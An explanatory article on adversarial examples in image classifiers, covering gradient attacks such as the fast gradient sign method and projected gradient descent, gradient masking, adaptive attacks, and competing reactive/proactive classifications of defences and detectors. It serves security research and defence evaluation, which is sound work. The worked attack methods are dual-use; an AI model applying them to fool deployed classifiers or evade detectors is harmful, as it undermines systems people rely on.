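# Reactive and Proactive Defences Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks

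## What adversarial examples are and what a defence has to do

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the best-known cases, an attacker adjusts the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a network that had recognised the animal in the picture now labels it as a different one, often with high confidence. Deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind most image and speech recognition, are vulnerable to such inputs, often even when their builders take special measures against them. Researchers have proposed many countermeasures, commonly sorted in surveys into reactive and proactive defences.

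*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition. Given an unaltered input x, a distance measure D and a small number ε (epsilon), an altered input x′ is an adversarial example if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the model misclassifies x′. The definition assumes that a change of size ε or less never alters the right answer, so an altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. Some authors also require that the model classified x correctly.

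### From spam filters to deep networks

Adversarial examples predate deep learning. *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 survey by Biggio and Roli, traces them to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, studied spam filters. These filters were linear classifiers, which added up a weight for each word and compared the sum with a threshold. A spammer could move the sum across the threshold by misspelling the words that most suggested spam, or by adding words typical of legitimate mail, and still leave the message readable.

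*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first presented in 2013, treated evasion as an optimisation problem. The method applied to neural networks and to support vector machines, a type of classifier that can draw curved boundaries between classes. Biggio, Corona and colleagues tested it on detectors of malicious PDF files, where an attacker cannot simply remove content, and found the detectors easy to evade.

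Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They wanted to understand what image networks learn, so they searched for the smallest change to a picture that would alter a network's answer. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected to see large changes to the object or its background. But the changes were almost imperceptible. AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled every picture in one set of altered photographs an ostrich.

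In their experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, reduced a classifier's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%. The direction of a perturbation therefore matters far more than its size. Adversarial examples also transferred between networks. Examples built against one small network fooled another, of a different size, 20.3% of the time, while random noise of greater magnitude never fooled the second network.

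### A classifier with 100 inputs

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave an explanation of adversarial examples that needs little more than arithmetic. A linear classifier with 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 0.05, produces a score of 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5. Because the score is above zero, the classifier assigns the positive class.

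Now an attacker lowers every input by 0.06, from 0.05 to −0.01. The weights add up to 10, so the score falls by 0.06 × 10 = 0.6, to −0.1, and the class flips. Any shift above 0.05 would have been enough, since 0.05 × 10 is exactly the 0.5 that the attacker has to cancel. (Had some of the weights been negative, the attacker would have raised those inputs instead. The rule is to move each input against its weight.)

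The class changed because a hundred small shifts all pushed the same way, which random noise almost never does. If a coin flip decided whether each input went up or down by 0.06, at least 92 of the 100 inputs would have to go down before the class changed.

Goodfellow and colleagues showed that in a linear model with n inputs and an average weight of size m, a shift of ε in each input can move the score by ε × m × n. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000. Deep networks are not linear, but their designers favour components that behave almost linearly because they make training easier. Goodfellow and colleagues took this to be the main cause of the vulnerability. Their best evidence was that an attack designed for linear models worked very well on deep networks.

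### How an attacker finds the change

With a linear classifier, an attacker can tell from the weights which direction to change the input in. A deep network has no single list of weights that gives this direction, so the attacker uses the network's gradient. Training a network means computing a loss, a number that measures how wrong its answer is, and then adjusting the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. The attacker also computes the loss, but keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input in the direction that raises it.

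The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here L is the loss, θ the network's parameters, y the correct label, and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the input. The method uses only the sign of the gradient, so every input moves up or down by the full ε. In the 100-input example, the loss rises as the score falls, so every sign is negative and the method produces the uniform downward shift described above. For a linear classifier, no attack of that size is stronger. On GoogLeNet, a deep image network, shifting each pixel value by 0.007, the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, changed the predicted label from "panda" to "gibbon".

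A single step works well only if the loss keeps rising in a straight line over the whole distance. Projected gradient descent drops that assumption. The attacker takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one. Whenever a step leaves the permitted region around the original input, the attacker moves back to the nearest permitted point:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

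Biggio and colleagues had already used a stepwise attack with projection in 2013. The version that became standard, from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), starts from a random point near the original input. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starts on each of several images to see whether the starting point mattered. The final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture is a reasonable reading of the experiment, but the experiment does not prove it.

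### Saying who the attacker is

A claim that a defence works means little without a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes. Carlini and colleagues argue that nobody can properly test the claim without one, because it is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

Attackers' goals differ by application. An attacker may want any wrong answer or a specific one (a "targeted" attack). In malware detection, usually the only error that matters is classifying a malicious program as harmless.

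The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make under a stated distance. The most common choice in image research, the ℓ∞ distance, is the largest change to any single input. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance between the original and altered examples, and ℓ0 is the number of inputs changed. The attack on the 100-input classifier measures 0.06 in ℓ∞, 0.6 in ℓ2 and 100 in ℓ0, so a budget has to be stated with its distance. Carlini and colleagues concede that threat models of this kind are "highly limited". A malware author, for example, cares whether the program still runs, and hardly at all how many bytes have changed. Carlini and colleagues defend small budgets as a minimum standard, because a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with fewer restrictions.

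A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, or craft examples against a substitute model and hope that they also fool the target. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) point out in *Adversarial Examples* that someone attacking a commercial online service is in this position. Biggio and Roli add that even this attacker usually knows something about the model, since anyone attacking an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and can guess what kind of images it was trained on.

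Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, even in a black-box setting. Security engineers call this Kerckhoffs' principle. A defender may still keep something secret, as cryptographers do with keys, if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn anew for each input meet these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtraction.

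### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The attack must be stated, as one network from Mądry and colleagues shows. They trained it on adversarial examples to make it more robust and tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

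| Attack on the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.3% |
| Projected gradient descent, 7 steps, computed on a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |
| Projected gradient descent, 7 steps, computed on a separate copy with the same robust training | 64.2% |
| Fast gradient sign method, white-box | 56.1% |
| Projected gradient descent, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |

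The network and the budget are the same in every row. A developer who stopped at the second row would have reported that attacks barely affect the network. The last figure is still only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack might lower it. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that no change within the budget can alter the network's answer. Methods that provide such a proof are called certified defences.

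Evaluations have to report clean accuracy alongside robust accuracy, because robustness alone is easy to get. A classifier that gives every input the same label is immune to every attack but useless. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against strong attacks, some ended up always predicting one class. A detector, which flags suspicious inputs so that the system can reject them, has a similar problem, since it can catch more attacks by rejecting more legitimate inputs. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask designers of detectors to report how the rejection threshold affects performance on clean data.

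### The attacker who knows the defence

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it. A test without such an attacker shows very little. Biggio and Roli give an early example from 2013, when Šrndić and Laskov attacked a detector of malicious PDF files built on a nonlinear classifier. The most aggressive strategy they could think of succeeded for only 0.025% of the malicious files, and they suggested that the nonlinearity gave protection. But their attack suited linear classifiers, and the protection disappeared when they later used the gradient attack of Biggio and colleagues, which handles nonlinear classifiers.

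A defence can also defeat the attacker's tools without removing the weakness, which researchers call gradient masking. Suppose the owner of the 100-input classifier rounds every input to the nearest 0.01 before computing the score. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient with respect to the input is zero, and the fast gradient sign method returns the input unchanged. But the rounding leaves the value −0.01 unchanged, so the earlier adversarial example still flips the class. An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when computing the gradient.

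Gradient masking was common in practice. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference, all of which their designers argued were robust to white-box attackers. Seven relied on some form of gradient masking. Purpose-built attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, within the threat model each paper had chosen.

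Defenders responded by testing more carefully. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that the share of defence papers with an adaptive evaluation rose from close to zero in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. They then picked thirteen recent defences, most of which had such an evaluation, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one using only existing techniques. Often the original designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, not as a random sample, and they do not conclude that the ideas are worthless. The pattern has still held up, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks have broken more than 50 published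 defences.

This record reflects an asymmetry that Athalye and colleagues describe. An attacker needs one method that works, whereas a defender has to show that no method does.

### Where a defence can act

A classifier's designers usually begin by choosing an architecture and, if they are careful, a threat model. They then train the network, which fixes its parameters, and deploy it. In the setting that Yuan and colleagues describe, an attacker can act only after deployment, by altering inputs, and cannot change the training data or the model. The system may flag an altered input or clean it before classifying it. Its owners may also study the attack afterwards and retrain the network, which starts the sequence again.

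A reactive defence acts on inputs at run time, typically by detecting adversarial ones, and leaves the trained network unchanged. A proactive defence makes the network itself more robust before any attack. These are the common definitions, but authors disagree about exactly where to divide the two.

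## How authors define reactive and proactive

MagNet, a defence that Meng and Chen published in 2017, rejects images that look unlike the network's training data and reconstructs the rest before the network classifies them. Biggio and Roli cite it as a proactive defence, while Yuan and colleagues list it as a reactive one. They agree on how MagNet works but use the two words in different senses, and other authors have added further senses.

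### Attacks already seen and attacks still to come

Biggio and Roli define a reactive defence as one that counters past attacks and a proactive defence as one that prevents future attacks. They take the distinction from computer security and from two papers they wrote with Fumera in 2014.

They describe each kind of defence as a sequence of steps. In the reactive sequence, an attacker studies a system and devises an attack. The designer then analyses the attack and responds, for example by retraining the classifier, as designers of spam filters have often done. In the proactive sequence, the designer models a likely attacker, simulates the attack, measures the damage and develops a countermeasure if the damage is serious. The designer repeats this process before deploying the system.

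Their reactive measures are detecting new attacks promptly, retraining the classifier frequently, and having human experts check its decisions. To find new attacks early, a company can run honeypots, online services that it deliberately leaves vulnerable to collect fresh spam and malware. It then retrains the classifier on what it has collected.

Biggio and Roli divide proactive defences into two groups. Security by design assumes a white-box attacker. It includes adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, and the rejection of inputs that lie far from the training data. Security by obscurity tries to hide information from an attacker who has to probe the system, for instance by randomising the classifier's output. They also discuss distillation in this group. It trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first, to make the second less sensitive to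 small changes in the input. They regard it as gradient masking, which an attacker can get around with a substitute model.

A system that rejects inputs at run time can still be proactive, because the designer sets the rejection rule before deployment, using the training data, and needs no example of a real attack to do so. A detector can also be reactive, if a company builds it in response to a reported attack. Biggio and Roli mention detectors in both roles.

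### Before and after the network exists

Yuan and colleagues mention Biggio's reactive and proactive approaches in their history of the subject but define the terms differently. For them, reactive defences "detect adversarial examples after deep neural networks are built", while proactive defences make networks more robust "before adversaries generate adversarial examples".

These definitions refer to different events. The reactive one covers what happens after the network is built, and the proactive one covers what happens before an attacker acts. Some work falls between the two. Verification is the clearest case, since a verifier takes a finished network and looks for a proof that its label for a given input is stable within the budget.

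For a linear classifier, the proof takes one line. Suppose the attacker's budget in the earlier 100-input example is 0.04. The attacker can lower each input from 0.05 to 0.01 at most, so with weights of 0.1 the score cannot fall below 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1. Because the score stays above zero, the class cannot change.

Verifying a deep network requires a search. Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex, decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold at once. The conditions describe the network's calculations, the limits on the input and a wrong output label. If no input satisfies all of them, no adversarial example exists within those limits.

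Yuan and colleagues classify verification as reactive because they think it might detect attacks that nobody has seen before. That would make sense if the network's owner ran the verifier on every incoming input and distrusted any label it could not confirm. But they also report that the verifier Reluplex is very slow and handles only networks with a few hundred nodes, so such a check seems more practical before deployment than on live inputs.

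Their reactive class also includes input reconstruction, which tries to turn an adversarial example back into a clean input. This goes beyond their definition, since a system can reconstruct every input without detecting anything. Their proactive class includes distillation, adversarial training and "classifier robustifying", their term for new network designs.

Yuan and colleagues sometimes put similar defences in different categories. They classify one robust design, a network that estimates its own uncertainty, as proactive. They classify a detector as reactive even though it also relies on uncertainty estimates, flagging an input when a Bayesian neural network is unusually uncertain about it. Another method they classify as reactive trains the classifier with a special loss so that adversarial examples are easier to detect later. Its designer has to intervene before the network exists,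 but its purpose is detection.

### Whether the defender changes the model

Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples - A Complete Characterisation of the Phenomenon*, derive three classes of defence (reactive, obfuscation and proactive) from what a defender can do. A defender can process inputs before they reach the model, hide information that an attacker would use, or harden the model against small changes. They add a hypothetical fourth ability, a native defence against every kind of adversarial example.

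Reactive defences in this scheme "do not change the model under attack". They act on the input before it reaches the model, either by detecting adversarial examples or by transforming all inputs. Proactive defences build models that are robust to small perturbations. Obfuscation defences hide sensitive features of the model, such as its gradients.

Serban and colleagues gave the obfuscation class no section of its own because they found that it overlapped heavily with adversarial training and new network designs. Their catalogue labels every defence either reactive or proactive, with distillation, for example, labelled proactive.

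The definition based on whether the model changes is the easiest to apply, but the catalogue does not always follow it. Grosse and colleagues proposed adding an output class for adversarial inputs and training the classifier to use it. This changes the model, yet the catalogue lists the method as reactive.

The catalogue lists PixelDefend as reactive and Defense-GAN as proactive, although both clean the input before passing it to the classifier. Both use a generative model, which is a network that has learned what ordinary images look like. PixelDefend uses its model to look for a more probable image close to the input, while Defense-GAN picks the image closest to the input from those its model can produce.

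### A correct label or a filter

*Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) sorts defences by their objective. Proactive defences aim to make the classifier label adversarial images correctly. Reactive defences identify adversarial images before they reach the classifier, and the system then discards those images or sends them to a recovery procedure.

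A defence can work entirely at run time and still be proactive, because the label depends on the defence's objective. Machado and colleagues classify Defense-GAN as proactive, along with a method that randomly resizes each image and pads its edges before classification. Both methods try to classify every image correctly, without trying to identify which ones are adversarial.

The distinction between reactive and proactive is harder to apply to defences that repair the adversarial images they detect, because these also aim at a correct label. Machado and colleagues reasonably label PixelDefend both proactive and reactive, since it uses its generative model to detect suspicious images and to correct them. But they label MagNet only reactive, although it also rejects some images and corrects others.

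Methods that differ only slightly can receive different labels. Papernot and McDaniel's deep k-nearest neighbours compares an image with the training images that produce the most similar activity inside the network. The prediction is more credible if those neighbours belong to the predicted class. Carrara and colleagues use a similar comparison, but discard the image when the resulting confidence falls below a threshold. Machado and colleagues call the first method proactive and the second reactive, so adding a rejection threshold to the first would change its label to reactive.

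### The schemes side by side

The table sets these four schemes against six methods. An empty cell means that the authors do not class the method.

| Method | Biggio and Roli | Yuan and colleagues | Serban and colleagues (2018) | Machado and colleagues | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Proactive | Proactive | Proactive | Proactive | Yes |
| Distillation | Proactive | Proactive | Proactive | Proactive | Yes |
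| Detectors | Proactive if they reject unfamiliar inputs; reactive if built for a reported attack | Reactive | Reactive | Reactive | **No** |
| Input cleaning | | Reactive | Reactive, except Defense-GAN | Proactive, unless combined with a filter; PixelDefend is both | **No** |
| Verification | | Reactive | Proactive | | **No** |
| Retraining on observed attacks | Reactive | | | | Only one scheme covers it |

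Two of the empty cells could mislead. Biggio and Roli list "decision verification" among reactive defences, but they mean experts checking a classifier's answers, not a mathematical proof. Yuan and colleagues use the heading "Adversarial (Re)training", but the methods under it generate their own adversarial examples during training rather than collecting attacks that someone has carried out.

Serban and colleagues count formal verification tools as proactive because they certify that a model is robust within some bound, whereas Yuan and colleagues see the same kind of tool as a way to catch attacks.

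Contradictions also occur within a single work. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (Pauling, Gimson and colleagues, 2022) describes denoising, which reduces or removes the perturbation, as a proactive defence. One form of denoising cleanses the input before passing it to the model. The tutorial describes input reconstruction as reactive, although it is the same operation, turning an adversarial example back into clean data before passing it to the model.

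Feature squeezing, another example from the same tutorial, simplifies an image, for instance by reducing the number of colours, and compares the network's answers for the original and simplified versions. If the answers differ too much, the system treats the image as adversarial and can discard it. Pauling and colleagues classify this method as proactive, along with denoising, although they describe it as a way of detecting adversarial inputs. Machado and colleagues call it reactive, as do Serban and colleagues in 2018.

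### Four questions behind one pair of words

Most of these disagreements disappear if one asks separately whether the defender develops the defence before or after seeing the attack, whether it operates during training or at run time, whether it changes the model, and whether it is meant to label an altered input correctly or reject it.

| Method | Developed before or after seeing the attack | Where it does its work | Changes the model | Aim |
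|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Before | Training | Yes | Correct label |
| Distillation | Before | Training | Yes | Correct label |
| Detector for unfamiliar inputs | Before | Run time | Usually not | Rejection |
| Input cleaning | Before | Run time | No | Correct label |
| Verification | Before | Usually between training and deployment | No | Proof that the label is stable |
| Retraining on observed attacks | After | Further training | Yes | Correct label |

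Adversarial training and distillation have the answer that suggests "proactive" in every column, so all four schemes classify them as proactive, whichever question each scheme is based on.

In every column, a detector for unfamiliar inputs and retraining on observed attacks get opposite labels. Under Biggio and Roli's definition, the detector is proactive and the retraining is reactive. The labels swap under definitions based on where the defence works, whether it changes the model, or what it aims at. Two people could therefore agree that a company needs "a reactive defence" when one means the detector and the other means retraining.

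Authors disagree about input cleaning because it has features of both categories. Yuan and colleagues count it as reactive because it works at run time and leaves the classifier unchanged. Machado and colleagues count most of it as proactive, since it aims at a correct label. Verification fits the two categories worst, because a proof about a finished network neither improves the network nor handles an attack. The owner can use it to judge how far to trust the network.

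The common definitions introduced earlier combine two of these questions: where a defence acts and whether it changes the model. This usually causes no problem, since most defences that act at run time leave the classifier unchanged. Exceptions include the extra output class of Grosse and colleagues, which requires the designer to train the classifier differently so that it can reject inputs at run time.

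Each question matters to a different person. Someone who uses a network that another company trained may be unable to change it, and so can only consider defences that leave it alone. The designer of a safety-critical system may be unable to discard an input, because the system has to respond to whatever is in front of it, and so needs a correct label. An operator with tight limits on response time needs to know how much computation the defence does on each input. Anyone who expects new kinds of attack needs to know whether the defence needs examples of an attack to work against it. Calling a defence "reactive" or "proactive" answers at most one or two of these questions, and which ones depends on whose definition is used.

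### An argument for dropping the pair

Serban, Poll and Visser dropped the distinction in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), two years after their first scheme. By then they defined the words much as Biggio and Roli do. A reactive defender improves the system in response to new attacks, and a proactive one tries to anticipate them.

They then point out that research on adversarial examples has concentrated on one threat, small changes to a single input, measured by a distance such as ℓ∞ or ℓ2. Because everyone working on such defences already knows about this threat, one can argue, in their words, that "most literature focuses on reactive defenses". On this view, even adversarial training responds to a known attack, and nearly every method is reactive.

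Whether a defence counts as reactive or proactive depends on how broadly one describes an attack. If "the attack" means any small change to an input within a budget, researchers have known about it since at least 2013, and defences against it are reactive. If it means the particular inputs that someone will send to a particular system, a designer who simulates them before deployment is acting proactively. Biggio and Roli use this narrower sense when they ask designers to model an attacker.

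Taken strictly, the objection would mean that almost no defence is proactive, because a designer has to describe a threat to prepare for it. Biggio and Roli accept part of the objection, conceding that simulation covers only the dangers a designer can imagine. They regard unforeseen dangers as the real threat in many security problems.

The label "proactive" can suggest broader preparation than a defence's training provides. Some attackers rotate or shift an image slightly, which can alter many pixels by large amounts. The result may lie far outside an ℓ∞ budget even though a person sees the same object. A designer who trains a network only on small pixel changes has not anticipated such an attacker.

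Serban and colleagues sort defences by their position in the processing pipeline rather than as reactive or proactive. **Guards**, such as detectors and input transformations, are placed in front of the model and do not interact with it. **Defences by design**, which include adversarial training, architectural defences and certified defences, change the model's architecture, training data or loss function.

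This is close to the test that the same authors used in 2018, but the new names don't suggest timing. The distinction is also useful to a buyer, because guards place no restrictions on the model they protect and input transformations need little computing power, while defences by design require retraining and more computing power.

The survey lists the verification method Reluplex among defences by design, but it fits awkwardly because it checks a trained network without changing it. Certified defences that change training to make a proof easier to find fit the category better.

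Serban and colleagues also rate the strength of 45 defences from one to three stars. All 19 guards receive one star. So do 13 of the 26 defences by design, including distillation and seven of the other nine architectural defences. All seven certified defences receive at least two. The ratings are one group's judgement in 2020, but they suggest that the broad category is a poor guide to strength for defences by design, which include some of the strongest and some of the weakest in the catalogue.

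### Usage in 2025

*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) still distinguishes proactive from reactive defences by when they act. Proactive defences anticipate attacks during training, and reactive defences act on corrupted inputs during operation. The framework applies the same model of the attacker at either stage, which makes the distinction unusually exact.

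They represent the attacker as a "channel", a probability p(x′ | x, θ) that an original input x becomes the altered input x′ when the network has parameters θ. The defender needs to know only how likely various changes are, not exactly what the attacker will do.

In the reactive version, the defender trains the network normally. When an input x′ arrives, the system considers what the original might have been and averages the network's answers over the possibilities. In a simple form, the training examples stand in for the possible originals. For a single setting of the parameters, the calculation is:

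p(y | x′) ≈ Σᵢ wᵢ · p(y | xᵢ, θ), where wᵢ = p(x′ | xᵢ, θ) / Σₖ p(x′ | xₖ, θ)

Suppose there are only two training images, and the channel gives a probability of 0.3 that the attacker would produce x′ from the first and 0.1 from the second. The weights are then 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 and 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. If the network gives the label "cat" a probability of 0.9 for the first image and 0.2 for the second, the defended probability of "cat" is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.725. The full method also averages over many plausible settings of the parameters.

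In the proactive version, the defender uses the channel during training. For each training image, the method imagines the altered versions that an attacker might produce and averages the probability that the network gives to the correct label:

Σₓ′ p(x′ | x, θ) · p(y | x′, θ)

If two altered versions of a cat image are equally likely, and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 for one and 0.2 for the other, the average probability is 0.5. Training adjusts the network's parameters to raise this average. At run time, the network classifies an input directly, without inferring its origin.

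Arce and colleagues prove that the two versions lead to different predictions. They also differ in their computational demands. The simple reactive version has to keep the whole training set at run time and calculate the probability of each possible alteration, which is often impossible for realistic attacks. The proactive version moves the heavy computation to training.

Each version includes a known defence as a special case. If the channel always produces the worst attack and the defender uses one setting of the parameters, the proactive version becomes standard adversarial training. If the channel adds random noise, the reactive version can yield randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. Randomised smoothing is a certified defence because the vote is provably stable within some distance of the input. Arce and colleagues therefore class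 a certified defence as reactive, whereas Serban and colleagues classed certified defences as proactive in 2018 and as defences by design in 2020.

Both versions also need a model of the attacker before any attack arrives. By Biggio and Roli's definition, both are proactive.

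## The case for detecting adversarial inputs at run time

Researchers proposed many detectors in 2016 and 2017, largely because attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly kept failing, and detecting them looked easier.

Most detectors leave the classifier unchanged. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, freeze the classifier's parameters before training their detector, so the classifier's labels for ordinary images do not change. Adversarial training alters the classifier and, according to Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) in *Feature Squeezing*, at least doubles the computation needed for training. They also note that attackers may use attacks the network was not trained on.

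Detection also suits people who cannot change their classifier. The detector in *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) reads only the classifier's final output, so a company could keep most of the detector after switching to another model for the same task.

Advocates add that refusing an input is often safer than guessing. Metzen and colleagues suggest that a face-recognition system could ask a person to check an identity whenever its detector raises an alarm, and Xu and colleagues imagine a drone that returns to base. An alarm can help even if the attack fails. Someone trying to get a malicious file past a filter needs only one success and can keep trying, but an operator who notices some of the failed attempts can block that client. (Some defences monitor whole sequences of queries for this reason.)

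The technical argument rests on the hypothesis that natural photographs occupy a tiny, orderly part of the space of possible images, called the data manifold. Most arrangements of pixels look like static. An attacker chooses a perturbation to mislead a network, without regard for the order found in natural photographs, so the altered image probably lies off the manifold. If so, a detector can look for inputs that lie slightly off it.

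### Rejecting borderline scores

A rejection rule can force an attacker to make larger changes. The earlier classifier with 100 input values gives the original input a score of 0.5, and lowering every value by just over 0.05 flips the class. Suppose the owner now rejects any input, clean or adversarial, whose score lies within 0.2 of zero. The attacker then has to lower the score by more than 0.7, to below −0.2. Since the weights add up to 10, this means lowering every value by just over 0.07. The earlier attack, which lowered every value by 0.06, produces a score of −0.1, so the system rejects it.

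The rule raises the budget the attacker needs by 40% without retraining, but it also rejects some unaltered inputs. For example, an input with the value 0.015 in all 100 places scores 0.15. The original classifier would have correctly labelled it positive, but the new system rejects it.

The rule also creates a new opportunity for an attacker who only wants to disrupt the service, because a shift of just over 0.03 now gets the original input rejected.

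Detectors for deep networks use more elaborate measures of suspicion than the score, but nearly all of them ultimately apply a threshold and have the same trade-off.

### Networks trained on adversarial examples

Metzen and colleagues attach a small detector network to one of the classifier's inner layers. They first train the classifier as usual, then generate one adversarial example against it for each training image, which gives a set that is half clean and half adversarial. Finally, they freeze the classifier and train the detector on this set to output the probability that an image is adversarial.

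On CIFAR-10, the detector was more than 80% accurate against every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% accurate against attacks that cut it below 10%. People could see no difference between the clean and altered images. But half the test set was adversarial, so guessing would have scored 50%, and a single accuracy figure does not separate missed attacks from false alarms. An accuracy of 90% could mean that the detector misses a tenth of the attacks and flags a tenth of the clean images, or that it catches every attack and flags a fifth of the clean images.

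The detector's performance on unfamiliar attacks depended on its training. A detector trained on small perturbations also caught larger ones from the same attack, but one trained on large perturbations did badly on small ones. Meng and Chen consider this a basic limitation, because the defender has to guess how the attacker will generate examples.

Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, train a separate detector network that takes the image itself as input. They report that it was more than 99% accurate and withstood a second round of attack meant to evade it.

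Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, test the extra output class for adversarial inputs mentioned earlier. They train one network, generate adversarial examples against it, and then train a second network on a mix of two-thirds clean images and one-third adversarial images labelled with the new class.

On MNIST, the second network put between 99.8% and 100% of the examples from the fast gradient sign method in the new class, but it caught only 83.8% of those from an attack that changes a small number of pixels. Accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. The owner also has to retrain the classifier, and avoiding that is the first advantage advocates mention.

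### Distance from the training data

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, measure how close an input lies to the training images of the class that the network has assigned to it. They make the comparison in the network's last hidden layer, just before the output, where they expect the data to have a simpler shape than in raw pixels. Let φ(x) be the list of activity values in that layer for the input x, t the label that the network assigns, and Xₜ the training images with that label. The kernel density of x is:

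K(x, Xₜ) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²), summed over all xᵢ in Xₜ

The bandwidth σ determines how quickly a training image's contribution fades with distance. Suppose σ is 1 and the class has two training images. An input at distances 0.5 and 1 from them has a density of exp(−0.25) + exp(−1) ≈ 1.15, while an input at distances 2 and 3 has a density of about 0.018. The detector flags any input whose density falls below a threshold. Some later accounts omit the minus sign in the exponent, which gives the highest density to the inputs farthest from the training data.

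Measuring density cannot detect an adversarial example that lands close to the training images of the wrong class. Feinman and colleagues therefore add a second measure, which uses dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off some of the network's units. They leave dropout on at run time, pass each input through the network 50 times and measure how much the outputs vary. The outputs usually vary more for adversarial examples.

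Uncertainty and density can each detect adversarial inputs that the other misses. One of the attacks on CIFAR-10 kept altering each image long after the network's predicted label had changed. Uncertainty was higher than for the original image in only 4.0% of these cases, but density was lower in 98.8%.

Feinman and colleagues combine the measures in a simple classifier and report the area under its ROC curve, which is the probability that the classifier scores a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random legitimate input. Guessing would give 50%. They obtained 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

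The legitimate inputs included both clean images and images with random noise. This makes the test more realistic because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, some systems may refuse adversarial examples but must still classify inputs that are merely noisy. The method's need for dropout is a practical drawback. Serban and colleagues think it "drastically limits" the method's impact, because newer networks can get better results with a different technique.

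### Comparing answers before and after squeezing

Feature squeezing compares the classifier's outputs for an image and a simplified version of it, and needs neither a model of the training data nor adversarial examples.

One way to simplify an image is to round its pixel values. To reduce a value between 0 and 1 to i bits, the system multiplies it by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds to the nearest whole number and divides by 2ⁱ − 1. With two bits, the multiplier is 3 and the possible results are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. If an attacker raises a pixel from 0.10 to 0.14, the multiplied values are 0.30 and 0.42. Both round to 0, so the change disappears.

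Rounding can also enlarge a change. If a pixel moves from 0.15 to 0.19, multiplying by 3 gives 0.45 and 0.57, which round to 0 and 1. Dividing by 3 again gives squeezed values of 0 and 0.33, so a change of 0.04 has become one of 0.33. Xu and colleagues give the extreme case of an image that looks uniformly grey because every pixel is either 0.49 or 0.51. One-bit rounding turns it into any black-and-white picture the attacker chooses. For this reason, they do not recommend squeezing alone as a defence. Comparing the network's outputs before and after squeezing catches such an image because the outputs differ.

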